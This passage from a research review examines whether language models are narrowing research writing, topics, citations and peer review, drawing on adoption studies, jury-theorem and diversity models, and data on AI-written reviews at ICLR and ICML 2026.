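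Some meanings may have no common phrase. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no shared concept for it. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends the idea to models that misrepresent people because they lack the cultural background to interpret them. Its example is a set of AI-generated group selfies from history, in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors all smile like modern Americans. An equivalent mistake in a clinical note, where a familiar diagnosis replaces a patient's unfamiliar description, would be hard to spot. The paper doesn't show that this happens in expert writing, and new concepts regularly enter standard English once somebody coins a word and others repeat it.

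It helps to be strict about when a loss counts as erasure. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, require anyone who claims erasure to say what the text plays down, what information it should have reflected, which alternative text would have been better, and which undesirable social pattern the text helps to continue. For the email, the better alternative is easy to write. For "discuss about", the claim depends on whether one objects to using American and British norms to decide what is correct, and counting deleted phrases can't settle that.

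### Dialect as a stand-in for viewpoint

Dialect is a rough clue to viewpoint, mostly because it suggests where a paper comes from. A paper with features of Indian English probably comes from India, so it is more likely than most to draw on Indian patients, soils or court cases. Editing the prose removes the clue but doesn't change what was studied. The falling accuracy of classifiers that identify authors' native languages is therefore a very poor measure of whether researchers' evidence or questions have become more alike. Even in unedited prose, dialect is not a very reliable clue, since a surgeon in Lagos and one in Boston may have learned from the same textbooks.

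Dialect is a much better guide to differences in knowledge when the wording is the evidence, as in witness statements, interviews, patients' accounts of their symptoms and studies of how an experience feels. I would worry more about a model tidying the quotations in an anthropologist's paper than about it rewriting her literature review.

A uniform style can make surviving differences of viewpoint harder to see. If the Vietnamese and English papers on outdoor workers all reported "adverse health outcomes", a reader might conclude that they had measured the same thing, even though some had counted deaths and others stomach trouble. Uniform terms can also make differences easier to find. Bennett reports a complaint that French doctors thought it inelegant to repeat a word and would switch to a synonym in the next sentence, leaving readers unsure whether the two terms meant one condition or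 two. A reviewer comparing 20 trials needs "relapse" to mean the same thing in each, or at least needs each author to define it.

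## Has the range of authors, topics and sources in research narrowed?

Language models could be both widening and narrowing the range of published research. They make it easier to write fluent English, which spares researchers much of the extra work and rejection that come with writing in a second language, so more people can publish. But they could also lead authors toward the same questions and references by giving everyone similar suggestions.

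### Who is publishing more?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

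To detect model use, the researchers compared word frequencies in human-written abstracts and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, much as Liang and colleagues did. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that resembled the rewrites, then compared adopters' output with that of similar authors who had no such abstract. They left out core AI research, which was growing quickly for other reasons.

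Adopting a language model was associated with a rise in output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, at 43.0%, 89.3% and 88.9% respectively. Researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 23.7% on arXiv and 46.2% on SSRN. If each of these two groups had posted 100 papers on SSRN before all of their members adopted a model, they would now post 189 and 146 papers, and the Asian group's share would rise from 50% to 56%. With the arXiv figures, it would rise to 54%.

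The way the method dates adoption may exaggerate the gains. It can only flag authors when they post a paper, so someone about to post five papers has more chances to be flagged than someone about to post one. Adoption dates will therefore tend to fall in productive periods. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to show cause and effect.

The increase in papers also doesn't mean that more people are publishing. The analysis follows researchers who already post preprints, so it can't show whether a Nepali ecologist who had given up on English-language journals has started submitting to them. Filimonovic and colleagues found that abstracts from non-English-speaking countries were moving closer to American ones, and they hope that lower language barriers will diversify the ideas available to later researchers. However, their data cover only published articles, and they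 cite a study of SSRN preprints in which these tools raised men's output more than women's.

### Complex prose no longer signals good work

Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, then checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of acceptance among papers without signs of model use, but a lower chance among papers with them. This side effect of easier writing could cancel some of the benefit to newcomers.

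The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. It also appeared when the researchers measured promotional language instead of complexity.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-assisted prose often disguises weak research. That may be right, but referees could also have recognized the style and marked the papers down for it. Either way, editors can now judge less about research from how well it is written. Kusumegi's team worries that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt the researchers who gained most from help with their English.

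### Do adopters cite a wider literature?

Kusumegi and colleagues found a small shift away from famous papers in what authors cited after adopting a language model, although a model trained on the whole literature might be expected to recommend those papers. Authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, though this increase was not statistically significant on SSRN. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had 2.34% less citation impact. Newer works have had less time to collect citations, which may partly explain the lower impact.

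Reading habits changed in a similar way. Microsoft added an AI chat tool to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The researchers used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to compare readers who arrived from Bing with those who arrived from Google. After the launch, Bing's readers opened books 26.3% more often relative to Google's, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited.

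Invented references can't explain the change in citations. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the researchers counted only citations they could confirm as real and are studying fabricated ones separately. But a real source may still be irrelevant, or the person citing it may not have read it.

These results also describe each author's reference list separately. If models recommended the same little-known books to everyone, the lists could include more little-known books and still have become more alike. Detecting this would require measuring how much adopters' lists overlap.

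### Scientists who use AI in their research

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. A classifier used titles and abstracts to identify 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI.

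The most common AI methods in these papers included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that analyse images. Most of the papers were not written with a chatbot's help. The researchers say that their method misses uses of AI that a paper doesn't mention, so a geologist who had ChatGPT polish her prose would normally count as a non-user.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. However, AI papers had smaller teams, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists. They averaged 1.99 scientists who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 on other papers.

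To measure the range of topics, the researchers drew batches of AI papers and of other papers, turned each paper into an embedding **p**ᵢ, and found the centre **c** of each batch. They called the distance from the centre to the farthest paper the batch's knowledge extent:

KE = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. This measure could be erratic because it depends on one outlying paper in each batch, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a measure of how evenly papers are spread over topics. Hao and colleagues tested several explanations and found that the availability of data mattered most. AI needs large datasets, so it draws scientists toward questions for which these already exist and away from questions where data are scarce, such as the origins of natural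 phenomena.

This compares two kinds of paper and doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it used to. Papers that all use neural networks have something in common by definition. Papers that all used electron microscopes would probably also cover less ground than the rest of science, but that wouldn't show that microscopes had narrowed it. The finding would be more worrying if scientists had dropped other topics to work on ones suited to AI. That is plausible given the rewards, but the comparison doesn't test it.

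Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They call such groups "lonely crowds" and suspect that their members duplicate one another's work. Some of the difference may instead arise because researchers in different fields use the same AI tools. A botanist and a cancer researcher who both use the same protein-prediction tool will cite it, but have little reason to cite each other. This would also explain why papers that cite an AI paper cover a 3.46% wider range of topics, on average, than papers that cite non-AI work.

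### The warnings of a monoculture

Two years before the *Nature* paper appeared, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett predicted a narrowing of this kind. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, borrow the word "monoculture" from farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but leaves a field vulnerable to one disease. They distinguish two kinds:

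- In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI. They give a precedent from social science. When online studies became popular, researchers relied more on asking people about their behaviour and less on observing it, because questionnaires are easy to put online.
- In a monoculture of knowers, AI tools replace people with different backgrounds, and scientists mistake the tools' viewpoint for an objective one.

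Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists might not notice this narrowing because of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI can test. A large number of new findings would strengthen the illusion.

Messeri and Crockett present this as a risk and offer no measurements of their own. They are mostly concerned with AI that summarizes literature, simulates research subjects, analyses data or judges papers. They consider routine tasks such as composing emails low-risk, and would presumably say the same of correcting a paper's grammar.

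Later writers use similar language for different problems. In *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden complain that AI has taken over conferences, journals and funding calls in the social and behavioural sciences, so every project now has to find an "AI angle". This trend in topics could happen even if nobody used a chatbot to write. James Evans, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* paper, has warned of "methodological monocultures", according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

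Others put more of the blame on science itself. Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, suspects that language models mostly worsen old problems by speeding up the "genre-fication" of research. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, blames the way science rewards researchers. If careers depend on the number of papers, a tool that produces papers faster will yield more of whatever the system already rewards.

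### Have topics narrowed since 2022?

If language models had narrowed the range of subjects, research topics should have become more concentrated after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign of this outside computer science, where topic diversity began to decline years earlier.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found that research had broadened. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields, and compared those scientists' recent work with the trend from 2011 to 2022.

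| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of fields an author published in | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Authors who published in a field new to them | 30.4% | 35.5% |
| Papers outside the author's main field | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Collaborators from outside the author's main field | 40.9% | 43.7% |

In 2025, the number of fields per author was 15.6% above the earlier trend, and the share of authors entering a new field was 23.2% above it. Researchers from low- and middle-income countries that are not English-speaking moved furthest from their earlier work. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to Chinese authors.

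An individual's range can grow while the group's shrinks. If three biologists who study frogs, ferns and fungi all take up machine learning, each covers more fields than before, but they now have one in common. Zheng and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly papers were spread across more than 3,000 topics. In major fields, the spread became more even after 2022. Authors who left their main field also spread more evenly across other fields.

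Their study doesn't show that language models caused the broadening. Authors whose papers had the strongest signs of model-assisted writing already worked in more fields before 2023, and the gap widened afterwards. People who like to explore new fields may also be quicker to try new tools.

The results are also compatible with a monoculture of methods, in which scientists apply the same few techniques to a wider range of topics. Engineering accounted for much of the movement, and artificial intelligence was among the other subfields that grew.

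The range of expertise among co-authors may also have narrowed. Authors who write about several fields usually have collaborators from several fields, but this link was weaker among heavy users of AI writing, and it weakened further after 2022. One possible reason is that a cell biologist who needs some engineering can now ask a model instead of an engineer. Her paper would count as more interdisciplinary even though no engineer had checked it.

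### How varied are the answers that models give?

Researchers increasingly use models to look things up, so the variety of the models' answers matters. Kirsten and colleagues asked leading models 100 times to write about a famous physicist. The models named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list and chose Einstein most often. When asked ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, they gave only Euclid's. Their answers varied more when they were explicitly asked for alternatives, but a large gap remained.

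Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, revised in 2026, made a much larger measurement. They put 200 kinds of request, such as "write me an essay about" a topic, to 27 models on 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and software grouped claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the effective number of different claims:

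D = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each, D falls to about 2.6.

Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, except in Alibaba's Qwen family, and the biggest jumps came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. This counts against the idea that models are inevitably becoming narrower. But Google's top 40 search results for the same topics were still more varied. They scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model. Wright and colleagues consider this gap a minimum, because their method undercounts the claims in the search results.

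Retrieval, which gives a model passages from web pages to work from, raised the model's score by about 70% on average. It helped more with American topics than with topics from most other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the US.

Models trained in English also reflect English sources more than local ones. In five of the eight countries tested, the answers represented claims from the English Wikipedia significantly better than claims from the local-language version, and the reverse wasn't true in any country. Cheaper translation therefore may not bring the Japanese literature on a Japanese bat into a model's answers.

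A higher D isn't always better, because D counts false claims as well as true ones. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, which Wright and colleagues suggest is because larger models memorize more. Smaller models might also score higher because they make more mistakes, since there are many more possible false claims than true ones about a topic like the Berlin Wall. Most researchers also read only a few search results or a single answer, so the comparison better reflects what a whole population would see than what any one reader would.

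### Knowledge collapse

The economist Andrew Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" to describe a future in which people get knowledge mainly through AI, which passes on an ever narrower part of what humans know. A related problem, model collapse, occurs when models train on text that models wrote. Each round of training loses some rare information, and a model that learns only from its own output can't recover it. The two problems could reinforce each other as machine-written text fills the web. Wright and colleagues warn that retrieval would then lose much of its benefit, because the pages it draws on would be as uniform as the models' own output.

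Would it help to have many different models? Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with very small models, since doing so with commercial ones would be far too expensive. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take a fixed amount of text from Wikipedia and divide it equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same model.
2. Train each copy on its share, then have it write new text.
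3. Pool and shuffle everything the copies wrote, and divide it equally among them as the next round's training text.
4. After each of ten rounds, test how well the models predict real Wikipedia text.

A single model did best at first, because it had all the text to learn from, but it then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Four models did best on average over all ten rounds, and in a run of 20 rounds the best number of models was higher. Larger models deteriorated more when there were only one or two of them. Adding 10% of real text in each round slowed the decline, but Hodel and West found that the number of models mattered more.

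They argue that different models correct one another's errors, but the experiment allows another explanation. Each of the 16 models trains on a sixteenth as much text as the single model, so it should change more slowly, whether the text is good or bad. Comparing the 16 models with one model trained on a sixteenth of the text would help separate the two explanations.

The test also measures how well models predict Wikipedia text, not the range of ideas they can express. A group of models could predict that text well and still leave out minority views, which are rare in it.

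Even if the result holds at full scale, counting companies would overstate the protection. Hodel and West treat 16 models as 16 distinct sources, but commercial models often give similar answers. If all 16 compare time to a river, they offer little more variety on that subject than one model would.

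## Why would the correction of errors depend on differing viewpoints?

Experts catch more of one another's mistakes if they don't all make the same ones. Mathematicians and philosophers have studied why, mostly with simplified models of voters, guessers and search teams. Some of these models apply to real experts much better than others.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

The oldest result is from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about groups that vote between two answers, one of which is right. If each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows.

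Suppose nine referees independently judge whether a paper contains a fatal flaw, and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that five particular referees are right and the other four wrong is 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁴. There are 126 ways to choose the five, so the chance that exactly five are right is 25.1%. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives a 73.3% chance that the majority is right. The majority would be right 65% of the time with three such referees and 98% of the time with 101.

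If all nine always err together, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each of them alone. If they all follow the same source on half of the papers and judge independently on the other half, the majority is right about 67% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another may still not judge independently, because something else can lead them all to the same mistakes. For example, two referees who have never met may have read the same misleading review article. The entry's list of such common causes includes shared evidence, concepts and methods, and "a shared language".

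Shared evidence limits how accurate even a very large group can be. In Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, the jurors learn about the crime only through what they see in court. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, a jury of thousands will still be wrong about that often.

### How many judges is a group worth?

Statisticians describe the cost of shared errors as an effective number of judges. Suppose *k* judges each score a paper, their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average score is

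σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

The average of *n* independent judges has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For 100 judges with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent judges is 100/(1 + 9.9), or about 9. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 3.

| Judges | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 |
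|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

However many judges join, the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. At a correlation of 0.1, going from nine judges to 100 adds only about four effective ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the formula for the effective number to estimate that a panel of nine language models was worth about two independent judges.

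Two groups with the same average correlation between their errors can reach correct majorities at different rates, depending on how those errors cluster. The average correlation also doesn't reflect any bias that all the judges share. If every referee scores every paper one point too high, the correlation between their errors doesn't change, but their average score is one point too high.

### When guesses cancel out

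A second result applies to groups that estimate a quantity, such as the number of people a disease will infect. The squared error of the group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. If the truth is 10 and three experts guess 6, 12 and 15, their average guess is 11. Its squared error is 1, which is the experts' average squared error of 15 minus the variance of 14.

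| | Guess | Squared distance from the truth (10) | Squared distance from the average (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 6 | 16 | 25 |
| Second expert | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Third expert | 15 | 25 | 16 |
| Average | 11 | 15 | 14 |

The group's squared error is (11 − 10)², or 1, which equals 15 − 14. The experts are typically off by about 4, but the group is off by only 1 because the low guess offsets the high ones. The rule holds for any set of guesses, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to many kinds of machine-learning systems that combine several models.

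More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean less error. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that changing a guess changes both the spread and the average individual error. If the third expert guesses 21 instead of 15, the spread rises from 14 to 38, but the average individual error rises from 15 to 47, so the group's squared error goes from 1 to 9. Three experts who all guess 11 have no spread and do as well as the original group.

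The social scientist Scott Page, who popularized the rule, once blamed the "madness of crowds" on like-minded people who are all wrong. Romaniega objects that a crowd that disagrees widely can be badly wrong too. He acknowledges that Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where Page warns against choosing the three people who disagree most.

Lecture slides by Page include a version of the rule that separates errors a larger group can remove from errors it can't. The expected squared error of the average of *n* guesses is

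(average bias)² + (average variance)/*n* + (average covariance) × (*n* − 1)/*n*

As the group of forecasters grows, the variance term shrinks toward zero, but the bias and covariance terms remain. If a popular chatbot led every forecaster to overlook the same risk, hiring more forecasters who used it wouldn't correct the error.

### Does diversity trump ability?

A well-known claim in this field is that a varied team can outperform a team of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) tested it with a computer simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The simulation has a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value up to 100. Each problem solver looks for high values using three step sizes between 1 and 12. For example, starting from point 194, a solver with the steps 1, 4 and 11 first checks point 195. If that is no better,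 it checks 198, and then 205. It moves whenever it finds a better point and stops when none of its three steps helps.

In the model, each team member starts where the previous one stopped, so the team gets stuck only at a point where every member is stuck. This holds however good the members are.

Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible solvers by their individual scores and compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten averaged 92.56 as a team and the random ten averaged 94.53. With step sizes up to 20, the best ten averaged 93.52 and the random ten 96.08. The best solvers did worse as a team because they were similar and tended to get stuck in the same places.

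However, the random team's members were almost as able as the best solvers. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3. Candidates for a job or a review panel can differ far more in ability.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem giving conditions under which a random group is certain to outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is wrong as stated, trivial once corrected, and irrelevant to hiring. The error is that Hong and Page left out a condition their proof needs, that every solution has a different value.

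Thompson explains the triviality with a die whose faces stand for six solvers. Suppose the six can always find the answer together, but none can do so reliably alone. If you throw the die 50 times and form a team from the solvers that come up, counting repeats, the team will almost certainly include all six and always succeed. If you throw it 10,000 times and choose the best 50 solvers from the results, you will almost certainly get 50 copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. The first team does better because the theorem assumes that copies of a solver do no better than one, but a real employer can't hire 50 copies of the same applicant.

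Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

In a comment printed with The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, Page replied that two randomly generated solutions have essentially no chance of having exactly the same value. He added that the theorem was meant to find out whether a random group could ever be certain to win, and that random groups often won in the simulation outside the theorem's strict conditions.

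Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reproduced the simulation with teams of nine, and the random team won on 97.6% of 1,000 rings. They also answered Thompson's point about randomness. Hong and Page's measure compares steps by position, so solvers with steps (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different, though they use the same three numbers. Teams that Grim and colleagues built to cover as many different step sizes as possible beat the random ones. By contrast, the nine best solvers on one ring used only five of the twelve step sizes.

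Grim and colleagues nevertheless rejected the popular lesson that varied groups beat experts. On a random ring, a solver's success is luck and doesn't predict success on another ring, whereas an expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge both this year's cars and next year's. So they made the rings smoother, giving neighbouring points similar values, and solvers who did well on one ring tended to do well on others. Beyond a certain smoothness the best nine solvers won, though only narrowly, by 0.760 to 0.756 at one setting. With a larger choice of step sizes, the random team regained the advantage.

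Other assumptions can reverse the result. Romaniega built a similar theorem in which the abler group always does better, because the diverse group contains one member who makes one kind of mistake. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

The simulation shows that the best team need not consist of the best individuals. But it is based on a ring of random numbers, so it is poor evidence for any particular policy, such as how a journal should choose referees. Grim and colleagues describe one writer who nonetheless relied on it to argue that medicine should move away from evidence-based practice.

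### Settling too early

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, studied how communities come to agree on the wrong theory because they stop testing the alternatives. In the models he published in 2007 and 2010, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each tests whichever looks more promising and shares the results with some or all colleagues. When everyone sees all the results, the community settles on a method sooner but is more likely to choose the worse one.

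Suppose an old drug cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures 55%. In a first trial of ten patients, the new drug will cure three or fewer about one time in ten, just by chance. If every doctor hears about such a result and returns to the old drug, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If some haven't heard, or don't believe it, they keep testing the new drug and may discover that it's better.

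Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Differing viewpoints need to last only until good evidence arrives. Zollman found that stubborn scientists could also keep a community from settling too early, but that stubbornness combined with poor communication kept it divided for too long. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, for instance when the two methods are almost equally good and the community is small.

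In Zollman's models, correcting an error depends on some people continuing to test the alternative, regardless of how they write. Language models could make that testing more or less likely. If every cardiologist asks the same model which treatments look promising, they may all abandon the same one at once. But a model that helps a doctor in Hanoi publish a contrary result in English could keep a treatment under study after others have abandoned it.

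### Criticism from different assumptions

The best-known argument that science needs a variety of viewpoints comes from the philosopher Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), which argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. Archaeologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution saw ancient chipped stones as hunting tools. Others, who assumed that women's gathering mattered more, saw the same stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants.

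People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of a community rather than of a careful individual. A community becomes more objective when people with different assumptions criticize one another's work. In the terms of the jury theorem, a shared assumption is a common cause of people's errors.

Criticism can correct errors only under four conditions. The community needs recognized places for it, such as journals and conferences. Its members have to change their views in response to criticism. They need some shared standards that critics can appeal to. And they must treat qualified members as roughly equal in intellectual authority, so that they don't accept an argument because of who made it.

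The last two conditions complicate the worry about uniform prose. Shared standards may include a shared technical vocabulary. And if colleagues discount a researcher's objections because of her English, the community doesn't benefit from her different assumptions, so an edit that leads colleagues to consider her objections can help.

Longino's argument is philosophical and doesn't specify how much variety is enough. One objection is that it seems to require communities to welcome people who want to exclude others. A plausible reply is that such people violate the condition of equal authority. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* gives her account some support with a simulation in which scientists with different standards for judging theories reached more satisfying results than those with the same standards, but only under certain conditions.

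### Which differences help?

All of these arguments concern differences in what people notice, assume, test or get wrong. Differences in wording help correct errors only if they come with differences of that kind, and dialect is at best a rough clue to viewpoint. Three referees who write in Indian, Scottish and Nigerian English will make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty dataset. Referees are likely to catch different mistakes if one checks the data, another the statistics and a third the ethics approval, even if their prose is identical.

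Critics also have to understand one another. Hong and Page left communication out of their model, and cautioned that people who represent a problem very differently may have trouble understanding each other's solutions. They suggested that firms might hire people who see problems similarly but search for answers differently. For researchers, that could mean sharing a language and definitions while using different methods.

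Some variety is just error. Suppose one referee is right 90% of the time, and an editor adds two who are right 60% of the time. Even if all three judge independently, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the editor would do better to trust the first referee alone.

Finally, a group can become more accurate even as its members become less independent. People who discuss a case share their evidence, which makes their judgments more alike but also better informed. A language model used to check papers could have the same effect. If it raised each of the nine referees from 60% to 80% accuracy but made them all err on the same papers, the accuracy of their majority would rise from 73% to 80%. With 101 independent referees, the same tool would lower the majority's accuracy from 98% to 80%.

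## Are peer review and AI oversight losing independent judgment?

If referees consult the same language model, they may start to miss the same flaws. Researchers can rarely test this directly, because nobody has a list of the papers that deserved acceptance. They can instead measure how many reviews are written by models, how much those reviews resemble one another, and whether different models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

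Human referees have often disagreed. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, note that NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

The best-studied case of AI-generated peer review is ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a Pangram classifier on all of them, sorting them into five categories from fully human to fully AI-generated. The classifier labeled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Emi also ran it on human-written reviews from 2022, and it labeled none of them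 fully AI-generated.

The share has probably grown. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. This is a share of text, not of reviews, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Pangram sells AI detection, but an independent test mostly supports its estimate that 21% of ICLR reviews were fully AI-generated. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish them or write new ones. Pangram detected 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, but it also labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated. At these error rates, the true share at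 ICLR would be about 19% even if models had polished all the remaining reviews.

The case is less clear for reviewers who jotted down their main points and had a model write them up. Saha and colleagues warn that detectors can label such mixed reviews as fully AI-generated, although the judgment in them is partly human.

ICLR papers had about four reviews each. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about one paper in five would have received at least two of them. The editor of such a paper would see multiple reviews that might have come from the same model.

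### Do AI reviews judge the same papers differently?

Abdulhai and colleagues, whose essay experiments showed models shifting writers' arguments, also compared human and AI reviews of the same papers. They used about 9,000 ICLR papers that had one review Pangram labeled fully human and one it labeled fully AI-generated. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the explanation that AI reviews went to better papers.

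The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human reviews 4.13. The paper's abstract describes the gap as a full point, but the difference between these averages is 0.3 points, or 7%.

Human and AI reviews also emphasized different criteria. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to list clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the strengths and weaknesses, and it may recognize a criterion more easily when another model has phrased it. Reviewers who hand over their reviews to AI may also be more lenient or hurried than those who don't, so the model may not cause the whole difference.

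A single AI review with unusual priorities could make a panel more varied. The problem comes when most of a paper's reviewers ask about reproducibility and none of them mentions that the method is impossible to follow.

### A randomized trial at ICML 2026

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML, a conference with over 24,000 submissions. One policy banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organizers randomly moved 10% to the ban.

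Banning reviewers from using language models made almost no difference to decisions. Committees accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer where models were allowed.

The trial doesn't show that models have no effect, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. Among reviewers assigned to a policy at random, Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser policy. So the trial compared heavy use with somewhat heavier use. If AI involvement raises a score by 0.3 points, as at ICLR, a 13-percentage-point difference in use would move the average by only 0.04 points, which is within the trial's margin of error.

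Kim, Deng and colleagues didn't report whether reviewers of the same paper agreed more when they could use models, but their data allow a rough check. If reviewers agreed more, their scores would cancel out less when averaged, so papers' average scores would vary more. The standard deviation of those averages was 0.72 under the looser policy and 0.74 for the papers moved to the ban, so there is no sign of greater agreement under the looser policy. But the spread also depends on the number of reviews per paper and how reviewers use the scale.

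### How alike are AI reviews?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI reviewers built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers used another model, which agreed with human labels 93% of the time, to identify criticisms that made the same point about the same part of a paper.

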